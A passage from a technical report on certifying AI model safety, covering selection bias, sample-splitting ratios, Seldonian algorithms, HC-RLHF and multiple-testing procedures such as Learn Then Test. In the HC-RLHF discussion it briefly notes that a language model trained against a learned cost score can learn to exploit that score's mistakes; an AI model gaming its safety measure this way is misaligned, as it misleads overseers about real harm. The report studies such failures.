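Neufeld and colleagues demonstrate this with a second simulation. One candidate has a true value of 4, all the others have a true value of 0, and each is measured with a standard error of 1. In each of 2,000 simulated data sets, the researchers selected the candidate with the highest score and gave it a 90% interval widened by the union bound (a Bonferroni interval). The interval contained the selected candidate's true value in 98.3% of the data sets. It did so 100% of the time when they selected the best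 candidate but only 81.1% of the time when they selected a wrong one, a miss rate almost twice the 10% that a 90% interval allows. These figures imply that they selected a wrong candidate in about 9% of the data sets, too few to pull the overall average below 90%.

The gap can be much wider for certificates. Suppose one of the 8 candidates has a risk of 0.1%, the other seven are just over the 1% limit, and their errors are independent. The developer selects the candidate with the fewest harmful responses on the 1,000 prompts, giving ties to the safe one, and certifies it if it has at most two, the threshold that the union bound requires for 8 candidates. An unsafe model wins only 0.37% of the time. But it can win only by having very few harmful responses, so it passes the test in about 60% of those cases, twelve times the permitted 5%. The overall chance of a false certificate is still only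 0.2%.

Conditional validity fails badly here, but if many developers were in this situation, only about one certificate in 400 would be false, because they would nearly always choose the safe model.

### When most submissions are unsafe

Certificates can be unreliable even when conditional validity holds, for the same reason as in the earlier example of 100 developers. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 submissions, each with one model and its own fresh certification data. Of these models, 900 are just above the limit and 100 are safe. The test passes 5% of the unsafe models and 74% of the safe ones, which is its power with 500 examples when a model's risk is 0.2%. The regulator will issue about 45 false certificates and 74 true ones, so 38% will be false.

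If u is the share of submissions that are unsafe, f the chance that an unsafe model passes and w the power, the share of certificates that are false is:

u f / (u f + (1 − u) w)

A valid test limits only f, the chance that an unsafe model passes. The share of certificates that are false also depends on how many submissions are unsafe. If half were unsafe instead of 90%, 6% of certificates would be false. A stricter test also lowers this share, but it needs more examples. A test that allows at most two harmful responses in 838 examples would pass 1% of the borderline models and 76% of the safe ones. With 90% of submissions unsafe, 11% of its certificates would be false.

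The result also depends heavily on how unsafe the unsafe models are. If the 900 had a risk of 2%, each would pass a test on 500 examples only 0.05% of the time, and fewer than one certificate in 100 would be false. The 38% figure is therefore a worst case, in which every false certificate goes to a model that barely exceeds the limit. Such a model is hardly more dangerous than one that barely meets the limit, so the share of false certificates is a poor estimate of the harm that certified models would do.

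Stating a certificate's reliability requires an estimate of how risk is distributed among the models that developers submit. Hu and Tang faced a similar problem when predicting how much accepted changes would be overstated, and they used the distribution of true effects from an earlier pilot. With 16 selection items, they predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points for first-round changes and observed 9.1. Their predictions for single settings were much worse, with 5.9 points predicted against 1.9 observed in one and 7.0 against 12.9 in another. Each of those settings had only four to six accepted changes, so some of the error is noise. Still, past data that describe a group of certificates well may describe an individual certificate badly.

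### Is unconditional validity enough?

Neufeld and colleagues argue for the conditional guarantee because, with only unconditional validity, an analyst who selects the wrong candidate is wrong twice, since the interval for that candidate is also more likely to miss the true value. For an AI developer, the second error removes the protection against the first. A certification test is meant to catch bad choices, and in the example with seven unsafe models it missed 60% of the bad choices.

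A defender of unconditional validity can answer that bad choices were very rare in that example, and that what matters is how often unsafe models are released. A procedure that releases an unsafe model 0.2% of the time is safer than one that does so 4% of the time, however it performs in the rare cases. This seems right for a developer who has to make a single yes-or-no decision. It is less convincing once the data are in, because the developer may then have some idea whether this is one of the rare cases. A near tie at the top of the ranking is a sign that the winner may have come first by luck, and unconditional validity offers no separate protection when that happens.

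The conditional guarantee also has a practical advantage. The union bound requires the true number of candidates, which developers can easily undercount by forgetting abandoned prompts or early versions of a model. Suppose a developer corrects for 8 candidates but really tried 40, all exactly at the limit and with independent errors. The chance that at least one of them passes on 1,000 prompts is then about 10%, twice the permitted level. A test on separate certification data, which has conditional validity, doesn't depend on how many candidates there were. However, the developer has to keep those data out of the selection, which may be as hard for an outsider to check as the number of candidates.

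The main argument against demanding conditional validity is that it can remove almost all of a test's power. Neufeld and colleagues accept that this happens in some cases, and that the unconditional guarantee may then be the more realistic aim. When an analyst uses all the data for selection and then corrects for the choice, a near tie between candidates leaves very little information for the test. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb (2021) that the resulting intervals are infinitely wide on average.

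That objection applies to one way of obtaining the guarantee. Using separate data for certification avoids the problem but leaves fewer examples for choosing a model and for certifying it. The union bound gives unconditional validity but makes each candidate's test stricter. Which drawback is smaller depends on the number of candidates and how hard they are to tell apart.

For a developer deciding whether to release one of its own models, unconditional validity is usually enough. It limits the chance of the mistake the developer most wants to avoid, and the developer knows best how many candidates there were. The conditional guarantee matters more if the developer also plans to publish an upper bound on the chosen model's risk, because customers will use that number without knowing how close the other candidates came to being chosen.

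A regulator has better reasons to require conditional validity. It sees one model and its test results, but rarely sees the rejected candidates. It also has to limit repeated attempts. If a developer keeps submitting a borderline model, with fresh data and a 5% chance of passing each time, the chance of getting a certificate by the fourteenth attempt is more than 50%. This can happen even though each test is valid on its own, so the regulator has to count failed submissions as well as successful ones.

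A user sees only models that passed and wants to know whether a particular one is safe. The answer depends on how reliable the certificates are, which neither form of validity establishes. The regulator could help by retesting a random sample of certified models on new data and publishing how many exceed the limit.

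## Sample splitting and the choice of ratio

Sample splitting uses each labelled example either to choose a model or to certify it, but not both. The developer shuffles the 1,000 prompts, sets some aside as certification data and uses the rest to choose among the 8 candidates. The developer then tests the chosen candidate once on the certification data. This test doesn't have to be stricter to account for the number of candidates, but splitting leaves fewer examples for both choosing and certifying, which reduces power. The loss of power depends largely on the ratio between the two parts.

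### Why a separate test is valid

Suppose the developer uses the selection data to choose candidate k. The certification prompts are independent of those data, so the number of harmful responses k gives to them follows the same binomial distribution as if the developer had chosen k before seeing any data. If k is unsafe, it therefore passes with probability at most δ. This is the conditional validity described in the previous section. It holds whichever candidate is chosen, so the overall chance of certifying an unsafe candidate is also at most δ.

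The UMass tutorial stresses that the guarantee holds however the algorithm finds its candidate, as long as the search doesn't use the safety data. A developer could choose a model with an unreliable automatic judge, an old benchmark or a hunch, and the test would still be valid, though a poor method would lower its power.

The argument requires the two sets of data to be separate. Suppose a developer chooses a model with 200 prompts and then certifies it on all 1,000, including those 200. If all 8 candidates are at the 1% limit and their errors are independent, this procedure certifies one of them 8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a test on the 800 fresh prompts alone. Overlap can also be hard to see. If some prompts are paraphrases of each other, a random shuffle will put versions of the same prompt in both parts, and a candidate that got lucky on one version will probably get lucky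 on another. The developer should therefore keep related prompts together when splitting.

The choice of model must also be final before the test. Suppose the chosen model fails, and the developer adds an instruction that makes it refuse the requests it got wrong. The new version will easily pass the same test, though its risk on other inputs may have hardly changed. It is a new candidate that the developer selected using the certification data.

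For the same reason, the developer gets only one test. Testing the runner-up after the first choice fails adds a second chance of wrongly certifying a model. With 800 certification prompts, a developer who tested up to 8 independent candidates at the limit, stopping when one passed, would certify one 29% of the time. The next section covers valid ways to test several candidates on the same data.

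Finally, nobody who influences the choice may see the certification results before the choice is made. A shared dashboard that shows every candidate's score on every prompt would break this rule. The simplest protection is to run no candidate on the certification prompts until the developer has recorded the choice. This also saves expert time. With eight candidates, 200 prompts for selection and 800 for certification, experts judge 8 × 200 + 800 = 2,400 responses, compared with 8,000 if every candidate answers every prompt.

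### How a Seldonian algorithm works

Seldonian algorithms usually rely on sample splitting. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) set out the framework in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* and named it after Hari Seldon, from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The usual alternative to limiting unwanted behaviour is to penalise it in the training objective, but the user then has to guess how heavy the penalty should be. In their example, a penalty half as heavy as needed leaves too much discrimination, and one twice as heavy makes predictions needlessly inaccurate.

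The UMass version first splits the data, then searches the selection data for a candidate. If the search looked only for the most useful candidate, it would often find one that fails the safety test. The algorithm therefore predicts the result of the test for each candidate it considers, and looks for the most useful one that it expects to pass. In this report's notation, it expects a candidate to pass if:

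x̄ + 2 × t × s / √n ≤ α

Here x̄ and s are the candidate's average harm and standard deviation on the selection data, t is the Student quantile for δ, and n is the number of certification examples. Without the factor of 2, this would be the bound that the real test uses, but with x̄ and s computed from the selection data instead of the certification data. UMass call the factor "a hack". They added it because the search tended to be overconfident when usefulness and safety conflicted. In that case, the most useful candidates tend to be near the safety limit, and those that appear to meet it often do so because their measured harm on the selection data was low by chance.

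In the running example, the factor changes which candidates the algorithm can choose. Suppose the developer uses 400 prompts for selection and 600 for certification. A candidate with two harmful responses in 400 has a predicted bound of 0.98% without the factor and 1.45% with it, so the algorithm rejects that candidate only when using the factor. A candidate with one harmful response has a predicted bound of 0.92% even with the factor, so the algorithm can still choose it.

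UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* gives each candidate that is predicted to fail a score of −100,000, minus the amount by which its predicted bounds exceed their limits. These candidates always score below those predicted to pass, but their scores rise as they get closer to passing, which helps guide the search.

The last step runs the real test on the certification data, without the factor of 2. The algorithm returns the candidate if it passes and "No Solution Found" otherwise. Because the test uses Student's t, which can be unreliable when harms are rare, researchers at UMass Amherst call this algorithm "quasi-Seldonian", their term for methods that rely on reasonable but possibly false assumptions. A developer with pass/fail labels can replace the t-test with the exact binomial test and keep the other steps.

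Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes. The algorithm could change a patient's insulin policy only if the data gave enough confidence that the change would not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. It never made a harmful change in 200 trials, while a standard algorithm often did, even with an objective that penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm could improve the policy safely with three to six months of data.

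A developer who gets "No Solution Found" needs to know which step produced it. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D*, which trains a fair credit model on 1,000 records, suggests searching for longer or with different settings if the search never finds a candidate predicted to pass. If that doesn't help, there may be too little data, or the limits may be too strict. Changing the search is harmless if no candidate has been tested on the certification data, but once one has failed that test, searching again and retesting on the same data breaks the one-test rule.

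### HC-RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (June 2025) applies this design to language models. The method, HC-RLHF, starts with two models trained on human comparisons of responses. A reward model scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. HC-RLHF then trains the language model to earn a high reward while meeting a pessimistic limit on cost:

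average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the highest average cost that counts as safe. The multiplier K is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the training batches grow and the second as the certification set grows. The researchers multiply the first by 4 and the second by 2, values they chose by experiment. With 4,000 certification examples and δ at 10%, the second term adds only about 0.04 standard deviations. Most of the pessimism comes from the first term because training batches are much smaller than the certification set. After training, the researchers run the separate safety test on the model, with τ as the limit.

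The researchers ran two experiments on safety. In the first, they trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times on sets of 1,000 examples, with τ at 0 and δ at 10%. All 30 models passed the safety test and were safe on a large held-out set. In the second, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on 72,000 examples and kept 4,000 for the safety test, with one run at each of five thresholds from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF returned a safe model every time, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, produced unsafe models at the two strictest thresholds.

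No failures in 30 trials is weak evidence for a low failure rate. The 95% upper bound is 9.5%, just under the 10% that HC-RLHF allows. That bound also assumes independent trials, but the researchers created the 30 training sets by resampling the same data. None of the trials produced an unsafe model, so they didn't show whether the safety test would reject one. They are therefore better evidence that pessimistic training produces safe models than that the test works. A more informative experiment would run the test many times on models just above the threshold and count how often they pass.

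A more serious limitation is that the cost model measures harm at every stage, including the final check on held-out data. Training a language model against a learned score can teach it to exploit the score's mistakes. The researchers describe this problem for rewards, and the same could happen with costs. A separate test set does not help, since the cost model will make the same mistakes on new prompts. The certificate therefore covers the cost model's average score. How strongly it supports claims about real harm depends on how well that score matches human judgement of the trained model's responses.

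An average cost below the threshold also allows some responses to be harmful. The cost model scored 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe, depending on the language model and on how helpful the response was. A harm rate of 1% to 3% would not earn a certificate in the running example. As a partly independent check, the researchers gave 100 new prompts to the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF versions of Llama and asked GPT-4o mini to compare the responses. It rated HC-RLHF's response as more harmless 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time. This suggests a real improvement, but it doesn't show how often either model is harmful.

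HC-RLHF would be safest if the cost model were used only for training and selection, and people labeled the certification data. The certificate would then be about harm as people judge it, even if the cost model was inaccurate.

### The ratio as an optimisation problem

Any ratio gives a valid test, so the developer can choose the one most likely to end in a certificate for a safe model. If the developer uses m of the N prompts for selection, that probability is:

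Σ Pr(select k using m prompts) × power of k with N − m prompts, summed over the safe candidates k

The two sets of data are independent, so we can multiply the probabilities. A larger m increases the first factor for the best candidate but usually decreases the second.

In the running example, suppose one candidate has a risk of 0.2% and the other seven are unsafe. The developer picks the candidate with the fewest harmful responses, breaks ties at random, and applies the exact binomial test. The table gives the results when the seven unsafe candidates each have a risk of 2% and when each has a risk just over the 1% limit. "Chosen" is the chance that the developer picks the safe model, and "certified" is the chance that it is both picked and certified. The calculation assumes independent errors.

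| Selection / certification | Harmful responses allowed | Power for the safe model | Others at 2%: chosen | Others at 2%: certified | Others just over 1%: chosen | Others just over 1%: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 / 913 | 4 | 96% | 49% | 47% | 25% | 24% |
| 200 / 800 | 3 | 92% | 83% | 77% | 47% | 43% |
| 227 / 773 | 3 | 93% | 87% | 81% | 51% | 47% |
| 372 / 628 | 2 | 87% | 97% | 84% | 69% | 60% |
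| 500 / 500 | 1 | 74% | 99% | 73% | 79% | 58% |
| 527 / 473 | 1 | 76% | 99% | 75% | 81% | 61% |
| 701 / 299 | 0 | 55% | 99.9% | 55% | 89% | 49% |

Whether 200/800 or 500/500 is better depends on how far the unsafe candidates exceed the risk limit. When their risk is 2%, 200 prompts are usually enough to identify them, and the extra certification data give 200/800 a small lead, 77% to 73%. When their risk is just over the limit, 500/500 leads by 58% to 43%.

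The second case shows how poorly a test of 200 prompts can rank similar candidates. A model with a 1% risk has a 13% chance of a perfect score, meaning no harmful responses to the 200 prompts. With seven such models, the chance that at least one has a perfect score is 63%. The safe model has a perfect score only 67% of the time, so it often loses or ties for first place. With 500 prompts, the chance that any of the seven has a perfect score falls to about 5%. Real rankings may be somewhat more reliable because the candidates answer the same prompts.

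When the developer picks an unsafe model, the certification test nearly always rejects it. When the other candidates are just over the limit, the procedure certifies one of them 2.2% of the time with a 200/800 split and 0.8% with a 500/500 split, well below the permitted 5%. A bad choice usually leaves the developer without a certificate even though a safe model exists.

The power of the exact test jumps at certain sample sizes, so with 1,000 prompts only five sizes for the certification set make sense: 299, 473, 628, 773 and 913. That is why a 227/773 split beats 200/800 in every column where they differ. A 400/600 split is a particularly poor choice because, with 600 certification prompts, the test allows only one harmful response and the safe model passes 66% of the time. Moving 28 more prompts to certification allows a second harmful response and raises the safe model's pass rate to 87%.

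The 372/628 split is best in the first case and within two percentage points of the best in the second. It is a sensible default for this problem if the developer expects the best candidate to have a risk of about 0.2%.

### When to favour selection or certification

More candidates make selection harder, because each one adds another chance that an unsafe model will score well by luck. With two candidates, one at 0.2% and one just over 1%, the developer obtains a certificate for the safe model 78% of the time when 200 prompts are used for selection and 800 for certification, and 70% of the time when the split is 500/500. With eight candidates, the 500/500 split does better, as the table shows. A developer with many similar candidates should therefore use more prompts for selection, or drop some candidates beforehand using evidence that doesn't come from the 1,000 prompts.

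When the margin is thin and there are few candidates, it is better to give more of the data to certification. If the best model has a risk of 0.5% and its only rival has a risk of 2%, the developer succeeds 40% of the time at 200/800 and 28% at 500/500. Adding six more rivals at 2% reduces these figures to 29% and 27%, because the selection set must then distinguish the best model from seven rivals. No ratio gives a good chance of success with a margin this thin.

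Selection takes far more data when the candidates still have to be trained, because the same examples are used to train and compare them. HC-RLHF's larger experiment used about 95% of its examples for training. The remaining 5% still provided 4,000 examples for certification, and power depends on that number rather than on the percentage. If the developer in the running example had 10,000 prompts, using 1,049 for certification would give a model with a 0.2% risk about a 98% chance of passing, and would leave 8,951 for selection. When data is plentiful, it therefore makes sense to work out how many examples certification needs and use the rest for selection, instead of keeping a fixed ratio.

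Using cheap labels for selection can also change the best ratio. The certificate is valid even if the selection labels are inaccurate, so a developer could use a language model as judge to rank the candidates on prompts outside the 1,000, and keep most of the expert labels for certification. How well this works depends on whether the judge ranks the candidates correctly. If it systematically misses one type of harm, it may favour the candidate that causes that harm most, and the certification test will probably reject that candidate.

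### Ratios in published work

There is no standard ratio. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% of the data for selection and 60% for certification, but calls this choice arbitrary and the best ratio an open question. The Seldonian Toolkit's credit example also uses 60% for certification. This is close to the 372/628 split that did well above, but partly by coincidence, because the best split there depended on the candidates' risks and on the jumps in the exact test.

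The Seldonian Toolkit can also search for a ratio. Its *seldonian.hyperparam_search.HyperparamSearch* resamples the selection data to create artificial selection and certification sets, runs the whole algorithm on them for each ratio, and estimates how often it would return a solution. This accounts for the difficulty of training and selection, which a power formula for a single candidate leaves out.

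For rare harms, however, the search has the same weakness as the bootstrap bounds described earlier. With 200 selection prompts, the model with a 0.2% risk gives no harmful responses 67% of the time, and the search would estimate a 100% chance of passing with any certification set of at least 299 prompts. The actual chance with 299 prompts is 55%. The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.utils.hyperparam_utils* can put a Clopper–Pearson bound on the estimated chance of passing, but this covers only the error from running a limited number of trials, not the error from harmful responses missing from the selection data.

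The most detailed theory concerns a different test, the split likelihood ratio test. It fits a statistical model to one part of the data, then checks whether that model fits the other part much better than the hypothesis under test does. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*, calculated which ratio gives the most power. The best share for testing was above one half in a problem with 6 parameters but below one half with 60, because fitting the larger model took more data. For a problem with 78 parameters, of which the hypothesis left 24 free, their method put 41% of the data into testing. An earlier formula, which did not account for the number of free parameters, gave a share of 51% and resulted in less power.

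Their numbers do not apply to the 8 candidates, because the developer compares a few finished models instead of fitting many parameters. The direction of the effect probably still applies, and it agrees with the advice to use more of the data for selection when the candidates are untrained. Their method also has the advantage of needing only the numbers of parameters, the significance level and a target power, all of which the analyst can fix before seeing any data.

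Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, found no consistently good ratio for conformal selection, a related problem. Conformal selection picks out promising cases, such as drug candidates likely to work, while limiting the average share of false picks. It normally trains a predictor on one part of the labelled data and uses the rest to decide which predictions are strong enough. In simulations with 500 labelled examples, the best of the 75/25, 50/50 and 25/75 splits varied, and Bai and Jin concluded that the ratio is hard to set in practice. Their own method, which uses all the labelled data for both purposes under strict symmetry rules, beat all three. But its guarantee covers the share of false picks among many cases, not the safety of one model.

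Splitting can also be the wrong choice when nobody needs a guarantee. Faraway (2018), in *Does Data Splitting Improve Prediction?*, identified three sources of error in an analysis: choosing a worse model, estimating its parameters less precisely, and reusing data. Splitting removes the third but increases the first two. In a simulation with five models to choose from and 18 or 48 observations, using all the data both to choose a model and to estimate its parameters gave better predictions than splitting in every setting. Among the splits, half and half was a good overall choice. Reusing data did little harm there because there were so few models to choose from.

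This result is a poor guide for certification. Faraway measured the average quality of predictions, and reusing data can do little harm on average while still making an unsafe model much more likely to pass. One of Faraway's compromise methods selects a model with part of the data and then estimates it with all the data, much like the earlier example of choosing with 200 prompts and certifying with all 1,000. Faraway's method often predicted nearly as well as using all the data for both jobs, but the approach in the earlier example produced false certificates 8% of the time.

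### Why the certification data must not influence the ratio

A developer who tries several ratios and keeps one that leads to a certificate is running several tests. This is the same mistake as letting the results decide when to stop labelling. If the developer can count the first 299, 473, 628, 773 or 913 certification prompts, whichever gives a pass, a model exactly at the limit passes 12% of the time. Keeping the ratio but reshuffling the prompts after a failure causes the same problem. With ten random 200/800 splits of the same 1,000 prompts, a model at the limit passes at least once about 15% of the time, even if the developer chooses the same model each time. The section on cross-fitting covers valid methods for combining results from several splits.

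The ratio can depend on anything except the certification results, including the number of candidates, the limit, results from earlier projects, and the selection data. For example, a developer could label selection prompts in batches, stop when one candidate is clearly ahead, and keep all the remaining prompts for certification. The size of the certification set would then depend on the selection data, but the test would still be valid because the developer would fix the size before looking at any certification results. If the candidates were closer than expected, the developer could move unopened certification prompts into the selection set. Prompts already used for selection cannot move into the certification set, because they have influenced the choice of model.

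## Testing several candidates on the same certification data

Sample splitting commits the developer to one candidate before the certification test. If that candidate fails, the developer gets no certificate, even if another of the 8 would have passed. The developer could instead skip the selection stage, apply a stricter test to each of the 8 candidates using all 1,000 prompts, and release any candidate that passes.

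### Why the developer may choose freely among those that pass

The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one unsafe candidate on the list passes. A procedure controls this rate if it keeps it at or below δ, whichever candidates are unsafe. The simplest such procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which uses the union bound and tests each of K candidates at level δ/K.

If no unsafe candidate passes, every candidate that did pass is safe, and the developer will release a safe model however the choice is made. Releasing an unsafe model therefore requires at least one unsafe candidate to have passed:

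Pr(the developer releases an unsafe model) ≤ Pr(at least one unsafe candidate passes) ≤ δ

The argument holds however the developer chooses among the passing models, so the choice can depend on the same 1,000 prompts. For example, the developer can release whichever passing model gave the most helpful answers. The winner's curse will inflate that model's helpfulness score but can't affect the certificate. The guarantee is unconditional, meaning that it covers the procedure as a whole and doesn't hold separately for each model the developer might choose.

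Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this argument into a general procedure for systems that have already been trained:

1. List the candidates without looking at the certification data.
2. For each candidate, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its risk is above α.
3. Apply a rule that controls the family-wise error rate at δ, and keep the candidates that pass.
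4. Release any one of them, or nothing if none passed.

Farzaneh and Simeone compared Learn Then Test with choosing the candidate that had the lowest measured error. They used 12 versions of an image classifier, a 20% limit on the error rate and a δ of 20%. Over 100 random divisions of the data, the lowest-error rule exceeded the limit 53% of the time and Learn Then Test 3%. A failure rate so far below the 20% that δ allowed suggests that the procedure had less power than it could have had. It used Hoeffding's bound with the Bonferroni correction, and both are conservative.

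Some procedures instead control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of unsafe candidates among those that pass. This is a weaker guarantee, and it doesn't protect a developer who will release only one model. If 20 candidates pass and one is unsafe, the unsafe share is 5%. But if the unsafe candidate is the most helpful, a developer who picks the most helpful model will release it.

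A longer list of candidates requires a stricter test for each one. The table shows this for the exact binomial test with the Bonferroni correction, using 1,000 prompts, a 1% limit and a δ of 5%.

| Candidates on the list | Harmful responses allowed | Power at 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 95% |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 86% |
| 5 to 18 | 2 | 68% |
| 19 to 104 | 1 | 41% |
| 105 to 1,158 | 0 | 14% |
| More than 1,158 | cannot certify | 0% |

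### Testing all 8 or choosing first

With 8 candidates on the list, a model with a risk of 0.2% passes 68% of the time. If the developer splits the data and picks that model, it passes 74% of the time after a 500/500 split and 92% of the time after a 200/800 split. The next table also accounts for the possibility that the developer picks the wrong model. It shows how often the safe model receives a certificate when, as in the previous section, one candidate has a risk of 0.2%, the other seven are unsafe, and errors are independent.

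| Procedure | Others at 2% | Others just over 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one with 200 prompts, test it on 800 | 77% | 43% |
| Choose one with 372, test it on 628 | 84% | 60% |
| Choose one with 500, test it on 500 | 73% | 58% |
| Shortlist two with 280, test both on 720 | 81% | 67% |
| Test all 8 on 1,000 | 68% | 68% |

Testing every candidate gives the safe model the same chance of passing whatever the other candidates are like, because the test compares each model only with the limit. It therefore works better than splitting the data when the unsafe candidates are hard to tell from the safe one, and worse when a few hundred prompts are enough to tell them apart.

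The shortlist is a compromise in which the developer ranks the candidates on 280 prompts, keeps the best two, and tests both on the other 720 at 2.5% each. In the table, it comes within three percentage points of the best procedure in both cases. A developer who doesn't know how close the candidates are should probably prefer it to either extreme.

The developer can also raise some candidates' chances of passing without lowering the others'. The Bonferroni correction allows each of the 8 candidates 0.625%, but a model at the limit gives two or fewer harmful responses only 0.27% of the time, so the eight tests use about 2.1% of the permitted 5%. The developer can give the unused part to a favourite, named before anyone sees the data. If the favourite may give up to four harmful responses and the other seven up to two each, the total is 2.87% + 7 × 0.27%, or about 4.7%. The favourite then passes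 95% of the time if its risk is 0.2%, the same as if it were the only candidate, and the others keep their 68%. Alternatively, the developer can name three favourites and allow each of them three harmful responses.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a more general version in which candidates start with unequal shares of δ. When a candidate passes, its share goes to the remaining ones under rules the developer wrote down beforehand. Holm's method, a well-known example, divides that share equally among them. This can add certificates after the first one but can't help the developer get the first.

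### When several candidates are safe

So far, only one candidate has been safe. If several are safe and the developer needs to certify only one, testing them all gives the developer several chances to succeed. How much this helps depends on how often the safe models fail on the same prompts. If they always do, they all get the same certification result, so testing more than one doesn't help.

The table shows the chance of certifying at least one safe model. Safe models have a risk of 0.2%, and the rest have a risk of just over 1%. In the last column, half of each safe model's harmful responses come from prompts that draw harmful responses from all the safe models.

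| Safe candidates among the 8 | Choose one, 372/628 split, independent errors | Test all 8, independent errors | Test all 8, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 82% |
| 4 | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| 8 | 87% | over 99.9% | 92% |

In the last column, adding more safe candidates cannot raise the chance above 92%, because about 8% of the time the 1,000 prompts include at least three that every safe model fails, and then none can pass. Real models probably share many of their failures, since developers often train them on similar data or build them from the same base model. Eight versions of one model with slightly different instructions may help little more than two independent candidates would.

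The bottom row is also weaker support for testing all 8 candidates than it looks, because a developer with good reason to think all 8 were safe could pick one at random, test it alone on all 1,000 prompts, and succeed 95% of the time.

### Testing in a fixed order

A developer who can guess which candidates are most likely to be safe can use fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing δ. The developer writes down an order, then tests each candidate in turn at the full 5%, stopping at the first failure.

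The procedure is valid because it can certify an unsafe model only if it reaches the first unsafe candidate in the order and that candidate passes. This happens at most 5% of the time, however many candidates follow.

The method suits candidates with a natural order, such as a safety filter at 8 thresholds. The developer starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step. On 1,000 prompts, each threshold may let through up to four harmful responses instead of two. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) uses the method to set a threshold for choosing patients who are unlikely to suffer an adverse event. The paper contrasts it with two standard approaches, separate confidence bounds for each threshold and bounds that hold for all thresholds at once. Separate bounds offer no guarantee once someone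 has picked the best-looking threshold, while simultaneous bounds are valid but often so cautious that few patients qualify.

A bad order loses the advantage, because if an unsafe model comes first, testing usually stops there and the safe models after it go untested. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the order and dividing δ among them. With two starting points, a model passes if it gives at most three harmful responses to the 1,000 prompts, and a model with a risk of 0.2% passes 86% of the time.

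The order must not depend on the certification data, but it can come from a separate selection set. Testing in this order doesn't raise the chance of getting at least one certificate compared with an ordinary split, because in both cases the top-ranked candidate must pass. But several candidates may pass, and the developer can then choose among them for other qualities.

Pareto testing builds on this. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, wanted to make a language model cheaper to run by skipping some of its layers, attention heads and input tokens, without losing too much accuracy. Combining the possible settings gave 6,480 candidates, far too many for the Bonferroni correction to leave much power. Their method has three steps:

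1. On the selection data, drop every candidate that another one beats on all the measures of interest. The remainder is the Pareto frontier.
2. Still on the selection data, order the frontier from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. On the certification data, run fixed-sequence testing along that order, then release the passing candidate that does best on the measures without a limit.

On five text-classification tasks, this method used the least computation of all the methods with a guarantee. Ordering all the candidates by p-value alone did worse, because it ignores differences in computation among candidates with similar accuracy. Methods that didn't correct for the number of candidates broke the accuracy limit more than the permitted 10% of the time.

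A developer choosing among models could do the same with harmfulness and helpfulness. They would drop any model that is both more harmful and less helpful than another on the selection data, and run the certification test only on the rest. With only 8 candidates there are few to drop, but with hundreds of prompts or thresholds, this step may determine whether any candidate can be certified.

### The intensive-care alarm study

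Heart monitors in intensive care raise many false alarms, but silencing a real one can delay treatment. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) trained a model to estimate whether an alarm is genuine, then looked for a threshold below which a system could silence alarms automatically. They defined the risk as the share of silenced alarms that were genuine and set its limit at 5%.

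They compared several ways of choosing among 59 thresholds, using about 1,555 labelled alarms in each of 15 runs, and checked each chosen threshold on other alarms.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Runs that produced a threshold | Of these, runs over the 5% limit on other alarms | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk within the limit | 15 | 10 | 83% |
| Exact upper bound, no correction | 14 | 3 | 72% |
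| Learn Then Test with Bonferroni | 14 | 0 | 57% |

Thresholds chosen by observed risk broke the limit in two thirds of the runs. Learn Then Test stayed within the limit whenever it returned a threshold, but it silenced fewer false alarms. This gap was much smaller at a 10% limit, where Learn Then Test silenced 89% of false alarms and the observed-risk rule silenced 91%. At a 2% limit, Learn Then Test never returned a threshold.

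Fourteen successes are too few to show that the failure rate is below 5%. The 95% upper bound would be 19% even if the runs were independent, and they weren't, because all 15 came from the same 5,037 alarms. Alarms from the same recording also depend on each other, which violates an assumption of the exact test. The evidence against the uncorrected rules is stronger, because ten failures in 15 runs are hard to explain by chance.

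Syed and Yasaei also tested a longer list of candidates. They added a second setting, a score for the reliability of the signal, which raised the number of combinations from 59 to 885. The number of runs that ended in a certificate fell from 14 to 11, and the extra setting didn't improve the policies that passed. In a stricter version, with separate data for choosing a policy and for certifying it, only 1 of 15 runs with the 885 combinations produced a certificate. Using the selection data to set how many combinations to consider raised this to 8. They devised that rule after seeing the poor result, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

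Although thresholds have a natural order, fixed-sequence testing failed in an earlier version of the project, stopping at the first step in 15 of 18 runs. The lowest threshold usually silenced no alarms, so there was nothing to count and the upper bound on the risk was 100%. A developer who orders safety filters from strictest to loosest could run into the same problem if the risk covers only the responses that the filter lets through. The order should start with a setting that lets through enough responses to test.

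### Stopping early and adding labels

The exact test requires a fixed sample size, but a test based on e-values does not. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the candidate is unsafe.

*Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains the idea with a casino. Someone who can make money on average at a roulette wheel has shown that the wheel isn't fair. Here the gambler starts with 1 unit and bets, prompt by prompt, that the candidate's risk is below α. After each response, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by:

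1 + μ(α − L)

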